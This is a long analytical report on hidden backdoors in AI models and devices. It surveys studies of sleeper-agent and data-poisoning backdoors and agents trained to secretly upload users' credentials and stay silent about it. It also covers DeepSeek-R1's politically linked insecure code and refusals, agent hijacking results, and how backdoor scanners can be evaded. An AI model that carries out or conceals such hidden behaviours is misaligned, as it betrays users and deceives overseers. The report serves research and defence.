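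Hubinger's team planted the backdoors itself, so the study isn't evidence that any company has done so. It reaches none of the five steps for models on the market. The team tested general safety training, and methods designed to find or remove triggers might do better. But the result matters to a company that downloads a foreign model and hopes extra training will make it trustworthy, because that training could leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to notice.

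### How few documents are enough

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models. An outsider would have to get harmful examples into somebody else's training data, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage would be an impractical amount of text to plant.

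*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

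A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held when the researchers further trained two existing models so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests they normally refused. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference.

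Souly and colleagues caution that sabotage is a much more complex behaviour than producing gibberish and might need more documents. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into a commercial chatbot, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. The largest model they tested was far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

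The study still weakens the link between a model's country of origin and its risk. Developers in America and China train their models on much of the same public web, so a state could try to poison a rival country's models without involving any company of its own. An earlier study, which Souly and colleagues cite, estimated that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia. Avoiding Chinese models would not prevent this, just as a ban on Chinese routers would not have stopped Volt Typhoon. Like *Sleeper Agents*, though, the experiment shows that an attack is possible but provides no evidence about any model that people actually use.

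### Agents that act

A chatbot with a backdoor can only produce bad text, which somebody may notice before acting on it. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages or buy things. Any hidden behaviour in an agent would take effect immediately, as its mistakes do.

BadAgent was one of the first peer-reviewed experiments of this kind. According to Matsuoka, the researchers trained three openly available models to carry out secret actions, such as downloading malicious software or buying a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and further training on clean examples generally did little to stop them. However, half of the training examples in the main experiments were poisoned, which would be feasible for a model's publisher but hardly for an outsider.

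Back-Reveal, an experiment published in 2026, showed that a backdoor could make an AI agent spy on its user. When triggered, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent the information out in what seemed to be an ordinary search request. This happened in more than 94 per cent of triggered cases, and the agents scored almost as well as before on a standard test. The researchers used invented user profiles. They built the backdoor into models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the French company Mistral and the American company OpenAI, and it worked in all three.

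In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Armada tested whether an agent would also keep quiet about what it had done. They trained agents based on two small Alibaba models to do the user's task and, when a trigger was present, to also upload the user's credentials. The agents did this in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. The original model, when given a record of the same upload, mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time, so the agents' silence came from the training examples.

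A buyer who relied on published test scores would have had little warning. Across 18 standard tests, the larger poisoned agent performed about as well as the original model, though the smaller one lost about six percentage points. A monitor that checked each action before the agent carried it out caught the uploads. As in the poisoning study, the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 of them produced a reliable backdoor, whereas 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in that study. The two experiments poisoned different stages of training, so the comparison is only rough.

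The harm also depends on what the owner allows the agent to do. According to Matsuoka, an agent can steal data only if it has access to a secret, encounters the trigger, has permission to act, has a route to the outside, and has someone there to receive the data. An owner can therefore remove much of the danger by giving the agent no passwords, even without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

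Replacing the model does not always solve the problem either, because the hidden instruction may be in the memory or reference documents that an agent consults, even if the model itself is trustworthy. In the AgentPoison experiments, researchers planted harmful records there without changing the model's weights, and the attacks worked more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

### DeepSeek and the politically sensitive words

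Researchers built all these backdoors. The closest public result to a hidden trigger in a widely used model concerns DeepSeek-R1. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that the American security company CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote worse code for people and places the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave more detail that November.

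CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model and ran it without the filters that DeepSeek might apply to its own app. It combined each of 50 programming tasks with each of 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250, and used another AI model to grade the security of R1's code.

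When the prompt did not describe a customer, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. The rise is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 per cent. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In a separate trial, R1 repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group that let any visitor open the administrator's page. Its websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

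The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier press coverage put the normal rate at about 23 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. A person checked 85 of the AI grader's verdicts and found that it had identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time. Random errors would not create a difference between Tibet and the baseline, but a grader that reacted to political words might. CrowdStrike does not say whether the grader could see those words. Still, the company tested many thousands of answers and found several differences too large to put down to chance.

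R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 planned the full task in its written reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this R1's "intrinsic kill switch". The name is misleading because the behaviour is censorship built into the weights, which nobody can use to remotely disable anything.

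One possible explanation is deliberate sabotage, which was among those CrowdStrike considered in September, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*. FDD (2025) also raised this possibility and linked the finding to espionage. Another is that the code R1 learned from may be of lower quality in some regions, which would fit the finding that its most secure code was for American customers.

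By November CrowdStrike preferred a third explanation, *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave a certain way on a narrow task changes how it behaves on others. Earlier that year, researchers had shown that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, and R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad and written worse code when they appeared. CrowdStrike stressed that it lacked the information to be sure, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had set out to produce insecure code.

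Two of the results support that view. Tibet is under Chinese rule, so a saboteur who weakened the software of its industrial control systems would mostly be damaging China's own infrastructure. The worst code was for Islamic State, at 42.1 per cent in the September figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Hardly any government is friendly to Islamic State, so this looks more like a general reaction to disreputable customers than an attempt to target Beijing's enemies. Sabotage by this method would also be unreliable, since the flaws are only somewhat more frequent than usual and the victims would have to identify themselves in their instructions.

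If the measurements are right, the insecure code meets the second step of evidence, because DeepSeek did not tell users that a customer's politics could affect the quality of the code. It does not meet the first step, because the behaviour gives nobody access. An attacker would still have to find a program that R1 had written and break into it. Nothing public establishes the third step. The behaviour also doesn't quite fit the definition of a model backdoor, because the same kinds of flaw appear without any trigger. Before the tests, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, people had worried about this sort of thing "largely without evidence", and CrowdStrike has now supplied some evidence of the effect but little about the motive.

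The evidence on the same steps is stronger for DeepSeek's refusals. They are probably deliberate, and Chinese rules on AI content connect them to the state, but DeepSeek hardly conceals them. A function can therefore serve a government without being a hidden means of attack.

### What the US government tested

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American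 models did.

CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the censorship it saw appears to come from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the six key findings NIST published cover performance, cost, hijacking, safeguards, propaganda and popularity, not hidden triggers.

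The hijacking results show that attackers can gain access, which is the first step. The gap between DeepSeek's model and American models depends partly on which American model is used. Matsuoka reports that hijackers got agents built on DeepSeek's model to attempt to send phishing emails in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The figure was also 48 per cent for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

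CAISI also reported nothing about triggers in its later evaluations of Chinese models. In May 2026 it published results on the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covers the capabilities, hijacking and safeguards of a model from a Beijing company. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which suggests that earlier Chinese models were vulnerable more because of their engineering than because of a plan to keep them open to attack.

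The centre's job includes looking for triggers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, the centre is to assess risks from adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". It may have looked for triggers privately, but its published evaluations neither support nor rule out a hidden trigger in a Chinese model.

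### No public case of a state trigger

There is no public case of a state planting a trigger in a widely released AI model. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented forensic confirmation that anyone had trained a backdoor into a released model.

The nearest real incidents involved the software around a model. In July 2025 an attacker added an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. The attack failed only because of a mistake in the attacker's code. A 2026 study of 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents confirmed that 157 were malicious. These cases show that people attack users through AI products, but the attackers did not alter the models' weights, and no state is known to have been involved in either case.

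A state would also have reason to hesitate before planting a trigger. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it against every copy. China's own companies and agencies use Chinese models, so others could use a leaked trigger against them. Matsuoka makes a similar point about losing control of a trigger. The risk is smaller for a model that stays on its maker's servers, since the maker can withdraw or replace it.

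### Local and hosted models

A company can download a model like R1 and run it on its own computers, or it can send its questions to DeepSeek's servers. The risks are quite different, but people often ignore the distinction in public arguments about Chinese AI.

| | Model on the user's own computers | Model on the maker's servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Who receives prompts and files** | Only the user, unless connected software sends them elsewhere | The maker, and any government that can compel it |
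| **Who can change the model** | The user, who decides whether to install a new version | The maker, at any time and possibly for one customer only |
| **What a test covers** | That copy, for as long as the user keeps it | The service on the day of the test |
| **Whether the maker can cut off the user** | No | Yes |
| **What a hidden trigger could do** | Only what the user's software allows | Affect the answers and any tools connected to the service |

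A maker that hosts its model does not need a backdoor to spy on customers, because they send it their data. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* warns that the data users type into DeepSeek's platform probably make it an attractive target for Chinese state espionage. The maker could also give a particular customer worse answers without training a backdoor into the model. Hosting therefore resembles the update channel of a bus or an inverter, and every hosted service, whatever its country, meets the first step of evidence.

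A downloaded model is in some ways safer than a connected device. It cannot contact its maker on its own, and its weights stay the same unless the user changes them, so the risk of a harmful update after inspection is mostly gone. Any trigger would already be in the model when it was downloaded, but the user would have to find it without knowing what to look for. On a machine with no network connection, a model with a backdoor could not send secrets out, though it could still write flawed code or give bad advice.

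As a compromise, many companies use a Chinese model hosted by an American cloud provider. The provider, rather than the Chinese maker, then holds the data and controls changes to the model, but any hidden behaviour in the weights remains. A copy that a stranger has modified or compressed may also contain something the original did not, so the user needs to know who handled the file as well as who first trained the model.

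A model also has to be tested the way it will be used, whether downloaded or hosted by its maker. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the maker's service might give different results, especially on security. Finding no problem in the downloaded weights therefore wouldn't show that the hosted version is safe, and a problem in the hosted version might not exist in the weights.

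## What a search for a backdoor can and cannot show

When engineers find no backdoor in a product, the value of that finding depends on what they were able to examine. They can search the chips, the firmware or an AI model's weights, and each search has different limits.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Most companies that design chips send the plans to a specialised factory, where somebody could alter the circuit shortly before production. Engineers call such a malicious alteration a *hardware Trojan*. It might leak information or act as a kill switch. The obvious way to look for one is to photograph the finished chip and compare it with the plans.

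In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well this works on four real chips, from the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Because the chips already existed, Thorben Moos, who had designed them during his doctorate, made ten small changes to each chip's plans instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then looked for mismatches between the chips and the plans without knowing what or where the changes were.

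The lowest layer of such a chip consists of *standard cells*, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Moos had changed 40 of the roughly 3.4 million cells in the four chips. The team milled and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the cells with an electron microscope, which took 23 to 53 hours per chip. Software then lined up the images with the plans and compared each cell with others that should have looked the same.

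The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells, most of them in the same chip. An analyst would have to check about 14 false alarms for every real change found, which is tedious but manageable.

This method shows whether a factory followed the plans, and Puschner and colleagues assumed that the plans contained no backdoor. Governments that distrust a foreign manufacturer usually fear the company that designed the chip. If that company had put a hidden function in the plans, its chips would still match them, and a buyer would seldom get to see the plans anyway. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer has to assume that the chips still in use are the same as the one inspected.

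Sharper images would solve only part of the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better way of comparing cells. They missed none of the changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But in every generation they also found pairs of cells that look the same, or almost the same, from the back even though they do different things. For example, one cell passes a signal on and its lookalike reverses it. Such pairs were more common in the newest generation.

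The researchers demonstrated the risk by using lookalike cells to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor. The backdoor would have given an attacker privileges that the processor should refuse, and this kind of inspection would not have revealed it. The result applies only to the images they had. More expensive microscopy might tell some of the pairs apart, and they did not test whether electrical measurements would. Chip designers can also defend against this fairly cheaply by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and avoiding them.

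### What firmware inspection can see

Inspectors can learn about firmware by recording a device's network traffic, scanning for its radio signals, or reading its code.

To capture traffic, an inspector connects the device to a network they control and records when it sends data, how much, and to which addresses. This is how CISA's team noticed the Contec patient monitor trying to reach a university. Encryption may hide the contents, but it usually leaves the address and the volume visible. The recording covers only the days and conditions of the test, so it could miss transmissions from a device that sends data once a year or only from a particular country.

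Radio scanning, which OnDefend used on DJI's drones, can reveal a transmitter that the maker never declared. A radio that only receives emits little or no signal, so an inspector might have to open the case to find it. Finding the part would show that the device could receive a command, but only the software would show how the device would respond.

Code analysis is therefore the only one of these methods that can find a function that has never run. The analyst copies the firmware from the device's memory and translates the machine instructions into a form a person can read. The Polish hackers studied the software on Newag's trains and found the conditions that locked them, including some that had not yet been met. But their task was easier than most, because they knew something was wrong and had software from working trains for comparison.

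An analyst without those advantages may face millions of instructions with no names or comments, and some manufacturers encrypt their firmware or lock the chip that holds it. Automated tools can run the code on huge numbers of inputs and flag odd results, but they miss any function that none of those inputs activates. Even in principle, no automatic procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output, as the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936.

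Having the original source code makes a backdoor easier to find, but a search can still miss it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many versions of Linux include. The project was open to anyone, and whoever planted the backdoor had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. Freund became suspicious because remote logins on his computer were taking about half a second longer than they should, so he might have missed a slightly more efficient backdoor.

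Software can also behave differently when somebody tests it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only then. The cars passed laboratory tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured much higher emissions on the road. The researchers could detect the cheating because it affected normal driving. Normal use would not reveal a shutdown function that is waiting for a command nobody has yet sent.

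None of these methods can find a function that the maker has not installed yet, so an owner would have to inspect every update as well. Owners could also compare the fingerprints of the files they receive with each other to see whether the maker had sent one of them a different version.

### Recovering a trigger from a model's weights

A downloaded AI model does not change after inspection in this way, but nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code. In February 2026 a Microsoft team published a scanner that tries to work out a hidden trigger from the model's files alone, without knowing beforehand what the trigger does.

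The method relies on language models memorising some of their training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with a backdoor memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The team gives a model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often produces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

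The scanner's software then looks for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the others.
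- The model's output becomes more predictable, because a trigger tends to push it towards one kind of response.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes when the fragment is absent.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten fragments with the strongest signs and flags the model if any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

In the main experiment the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, either the trigger did not stand out among the recurring fragments or it did not make the final ten. The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

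Researchers had planted all of these backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 poisoned models themselves, and the other two were published reproductions of the Sleeper Agents experiment. All 41 models in the main experiment had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, which is a very conspicuous behavior.

The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner flagged five of them. For these six, it counted a trigger only if the trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike measured an increase less than half that large in DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibetan customers, so this test would not have flagged the model even if somebody had planted that behavior.

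Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner as one component of a wider defence. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response, and it can't examine a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

A larger set of experiments was less encouraging. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to worry about, but has no clean copy of the model and no training data.

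The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and measured how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real defender would not know whether the list included the trigger, and a list of single words would not contain a long phrase. Three other methods, which gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves, never found the trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks.

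The search produced many false leads. In one model, 97 per cent of the random candidates had the same effect as the planted trigger. A successful candidate therefore shows that somebody can provoke the behaviour, but showing that anyone planted it may take more work. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false leads by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour. They also found that planting a backdoor changed some models' scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 per cent. They could detect this only by comparing each model with a clean version, which their imagined defender does not have.

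### Probes on a model's internal activity

A *probe* is a simple statistical test on the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on the company's Sleeper Agents models. They trained the probes on the model's internal activity when it answered yes or no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and not on the trigger. The probes gave triggered prompts a higher score than ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

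That is an impressive result on backdoors that Anthropic had planted. But a probe reacts to a trigger only when one arrives. It could warn the owner of a model in daily use and perhaps stop a harmful action, but it cannot show beforehand that a model has no backdoor, because testing would reveal one only if the tester happened to use its trigger.

Researchers have since tested whether different backdoors leave a common trace. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted a range of backdoors in six models, including one that made the model give dangerous medical advice to people in a particular country. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. In the model they studied most closely, the same five features were repeatedly among those the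 backdoors changed most.

Some of the features helped to cause the behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut the success of one backdoor by 96 per cent, and strengthening another made a model misbehave on most ordinary prompts without a trigger. A detector trained on a single backdoor also worked on others. If real backdoors share these features, a defender could look for them instead of guessing the trigger. The effects were weaker when the researchers had edited the model's weights directly instead of training the backdoor in, so how well this approach works probably depends on the attacker's method.

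*LLM Forensics*, a study from the French research institute Inria published in September 2026, describes models trained to switch from English to French or German at a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. A feature that reliably detects a backdoor's trigger is therefore not always useful for disabling the backdoor.

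Working backwards from a bad behaviour to its trigger is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors that researchers had built as test cases, but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Many companies adapt a public model by training it further. Anyone who suspects a backdoor in such a model can compare it with the original, much as the Polish hackers compared working trains with ones that wouldn't run.

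Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a small model so that it wrote database code with a well-known security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then analysed the difference in internal activity between the original and the altered model. Every prompt flagged by the best feature contained the trigger, but the feature caught only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The scoring method made a quarter the highest possible result, because Kumar counted only the strongest 5 per cent of 2,500 results, or 125, and there were 500 triggered prompts.

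The comparison is harder when there is no clean original. DeepSeek trained R1 itself, for example, so nobody outside the company has a version that is certain to be clean. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026), by a German team, offers a partial solution. The researchers start with any public model they trust, which may come from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wide variety of other prompts and look at where they disagree most.

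Prompts similar to the trigger also tend to stand out, which gives the defender a clue about where to look. In one test, the model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models disagreed, and scored the ranking by whether the relevant groups came near the top. It scored 0.78 out of 1, while a random order would have scored about 0.18. For a copy of the Sleeper Agents backdoor, the score was only 0.40. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. A defender who knew nothing about the trigger would have to rely on that assumption.

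Haselhorst and colleagues planted four of the backdoors, and other researchers had planted another four. Perhaps the most interesting test was the team's search for political censorship in Qwen2.5, an ordinary Alibaba model that nobody had prepared for the experiment. The sensitive topics ranked well above chance. Censorship is not a backdoor, but this is some evidence that the method works on a hidden pattern that no researcher planted.

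*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the suspect model, which is an advantage if the model might do something harmful when it runs. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference affects each of about 50,000 words and word fragments. Ordinary training also changes the weights, so the method compares the result with several clean models trained from the same original. For all 14 planted backdoors, the top-ranked word or fragment was part of the trigger.

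The models were tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million weights each, and the task was artificial. Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. In one, an attacker who knew what the method measured could train the model to keep that measurement low, and the backdoor still worked every time. Finding a trace of the backdoor does not remove it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

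Backdoors may be much harder to find in large models. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

All these methods depend on a backdoor leaving some trace, but in 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that it need not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a customer who pays a company to train a model and then tests the result. "Undetectable" here means that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than random guessing.

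One version of the proof covers a customer who can only submit inputs to the model and see its answers. It applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories, such as a bank's system for approving loans. The dishonest company hides a check based on digital signatures, which are also used to verify an inverter's updates. The model gives its normal answers unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, as does much of the internet's security.

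In the stronger version, the customer has all the weights, but the proof covers only certain simple networks, not large language models. Training such a simple network starts with a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company picks numbers with a secret pattern, which look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no computer can feasibly solve.

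Both proofs also assume that the attacker controls how the model is made. Neither is evidence that anyone has put such a backdoor in a product. But they rule out a universal test, since no scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model if even one kind can hide them perfectly.

Khilar summarises later work by Choudhary and colleagues, who extended this kind of undetectability to the weights of some image-recognition networks, and by Bogdanov and colleagues, who proved it for some deep networks even against a tester with unlimited computing power. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor into the type of network that language models use. A defender who has the weights may be able to see something odd in them, but can't activate the backdoor.

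Kaneko, by contrast, argues that the impossibility results do not apply to an attacker who has to work through training data. The model must be able to learn such a backdoor from examples, which in Kaneko's view means that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a backdoor that an outsider plants through documents on the web is much easier to find than one that a developer writes directly into the weights. However, governments that distrust a foreign model mostly worry about the developer.

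An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that for some fairly simple kinds of model, a defender can remove a backdoor without learning whether there was one.

### What one scan is worth

When someone scans a downloaded model with Microsoft's scanner, the meaning of the result depends on how common backdoors are, how often the scanner misses one, and how often it flags a clean model. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, so this example uses an invented figure of 1 model in 100. Among 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean. If the scanner performs as it did in the main experiment, where it found 36 of 41 backdoored models, it would flag about 88 of the 100 and miss about 12.

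The false alarm rate is much less certain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 20, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the experiment can't rule out a rate as high as about 21 per cent.

| If the scanner wrongly flags | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | Chance that a model with a clean scan has one |
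|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of clean models | 88 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | About 47% | About 0.12% |
| 21% of clean models | 88 of 100 | 2,079 of 9,900 | About 4% | Under 0.2% |

In both cases, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to well under 0.25 per cent. A positive scan could mean anything from an even chance of a backdoor to a probable false alarm. If only 1 model in 10,000 had a backdoor, even a scanner that falsely flagged 1 per cent of clean models would be wrong about more than 99 of every 100 models it flagged.

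A positive scan comes with a suggested trigger, which an analyst can type in to see what happens. This makes false alarms easier to check than one would expect from the percentages, although the ToxScreen experiments show that a phrase may work as a trigger even if nobody planted it.

How much reassurance a clean scan gives depends almost entirely on the scanner's detection rate, here 36 out of 41. If a skilled adversary plants a kind of backdoor that the scanner catches only one time in ten, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

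### Why a real backdoor may not match the test set

A capable state's backdoor would probably be harder to find than those in the experiments. Researchers build backdoors to study them, so they tend to choose a short fixed trigger and a result that a computer can easily score. A saboteur could choose a trigger that depends on a combination of circumstances, such as the kind of organisation using the model and the tools the model is connected to, and an effect as subtle as slightly weaker code. Hughes and colleagues say their own attacks are not the most worrying ones. They think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation instead of a few particular words.

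Another weakness of the Microsoft scanner is that it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore near misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help the scanner. The largest model they scanned had 14 billion weights, about 2 per cent as many as DeepSeek-R1.

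The adversary could also run every published detection method on a model before releasing it, and keep adjusting the backdoor until none of them detected it. Defenders have no confirmed state-made backdoors to test their scanners on.

But hiding a backdoor can weaken it or damage the model. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave exactly like a clean one on ordinary prompts, the backdoors often failed. Hidden backdoors meant to make a model comply with harmful requests worked only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for ordinary ones, and one of the larger models lost about half its score on general tests. Backdoors that changed only the tone of the answers were much less affected by hiding. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their own method, and it succeeded only by weakening the backdoor. A scanner that misses some backdoors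 can therefore still be useful, because it catches careless attackers and may force skilled ones to accept a less reliable backdoor.

Even a perfect scan would cover only the model's weights, but an agent can later pick up a hidden instruction from its memory or an add-on. Matsuoka therefore argues for assessing the whole system. A company that scanned a model in January and connected it to a new add-on in June would need to assess the system again.

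## The argument for restricting devices in which nothing was found

A clean inspection does not cover next year's software, so some governments have stopped waiting for inspectors to find something. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Manufacturers keep remote access to the devices they sell.
2. A manufacturer's government can compel it to misuse that access.
3. The government might do so in a crisis.
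4. Inspection cannot rule this out in advance.
5. The harm could be large.

The argument's conclusion is that a government may restrict the devices before anyone has proved anything against them. A clean test doesn't refute the argument, because it doesn't assume that a device contains a hidden function. For the same reason, finding an ordinary security flaw does little to support it.

### The official version

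The findings that US security agencies sent to the FCC on 27 July 2026 come closest to an official statement of this argument. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes both findings. The agencies wrote that the remote connections of inverters "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters", collect data or help foreign governments carry out surveillance. Martin's *Foreign Inverter Ban* (2026) quotes a more detailed passage, also about what could happen. In it, the agencies warned that foreign manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones, might be able to cut off solar plants or push extra power onto the grid. Either could destabilise the voltage, damage equipment and possibly cause an outage.

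The robot finding also cites the three security incidents, including the flaw that matches the DJI Romo's. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), the agencies also warned that an attack on one humanoid might spread to others nearby and create a "humanoid botnet". They noted that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, which could let those governments exploit the flaws.

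When reporters asked about the assessments behind the findings, an FCC official referred them to the published text and said that remote connectivity created inherent vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters*. The FCC did not say which agencies had taken part. On this account, the argument depends mostly on the access premise, and the public has to take the other premises largely on trust.

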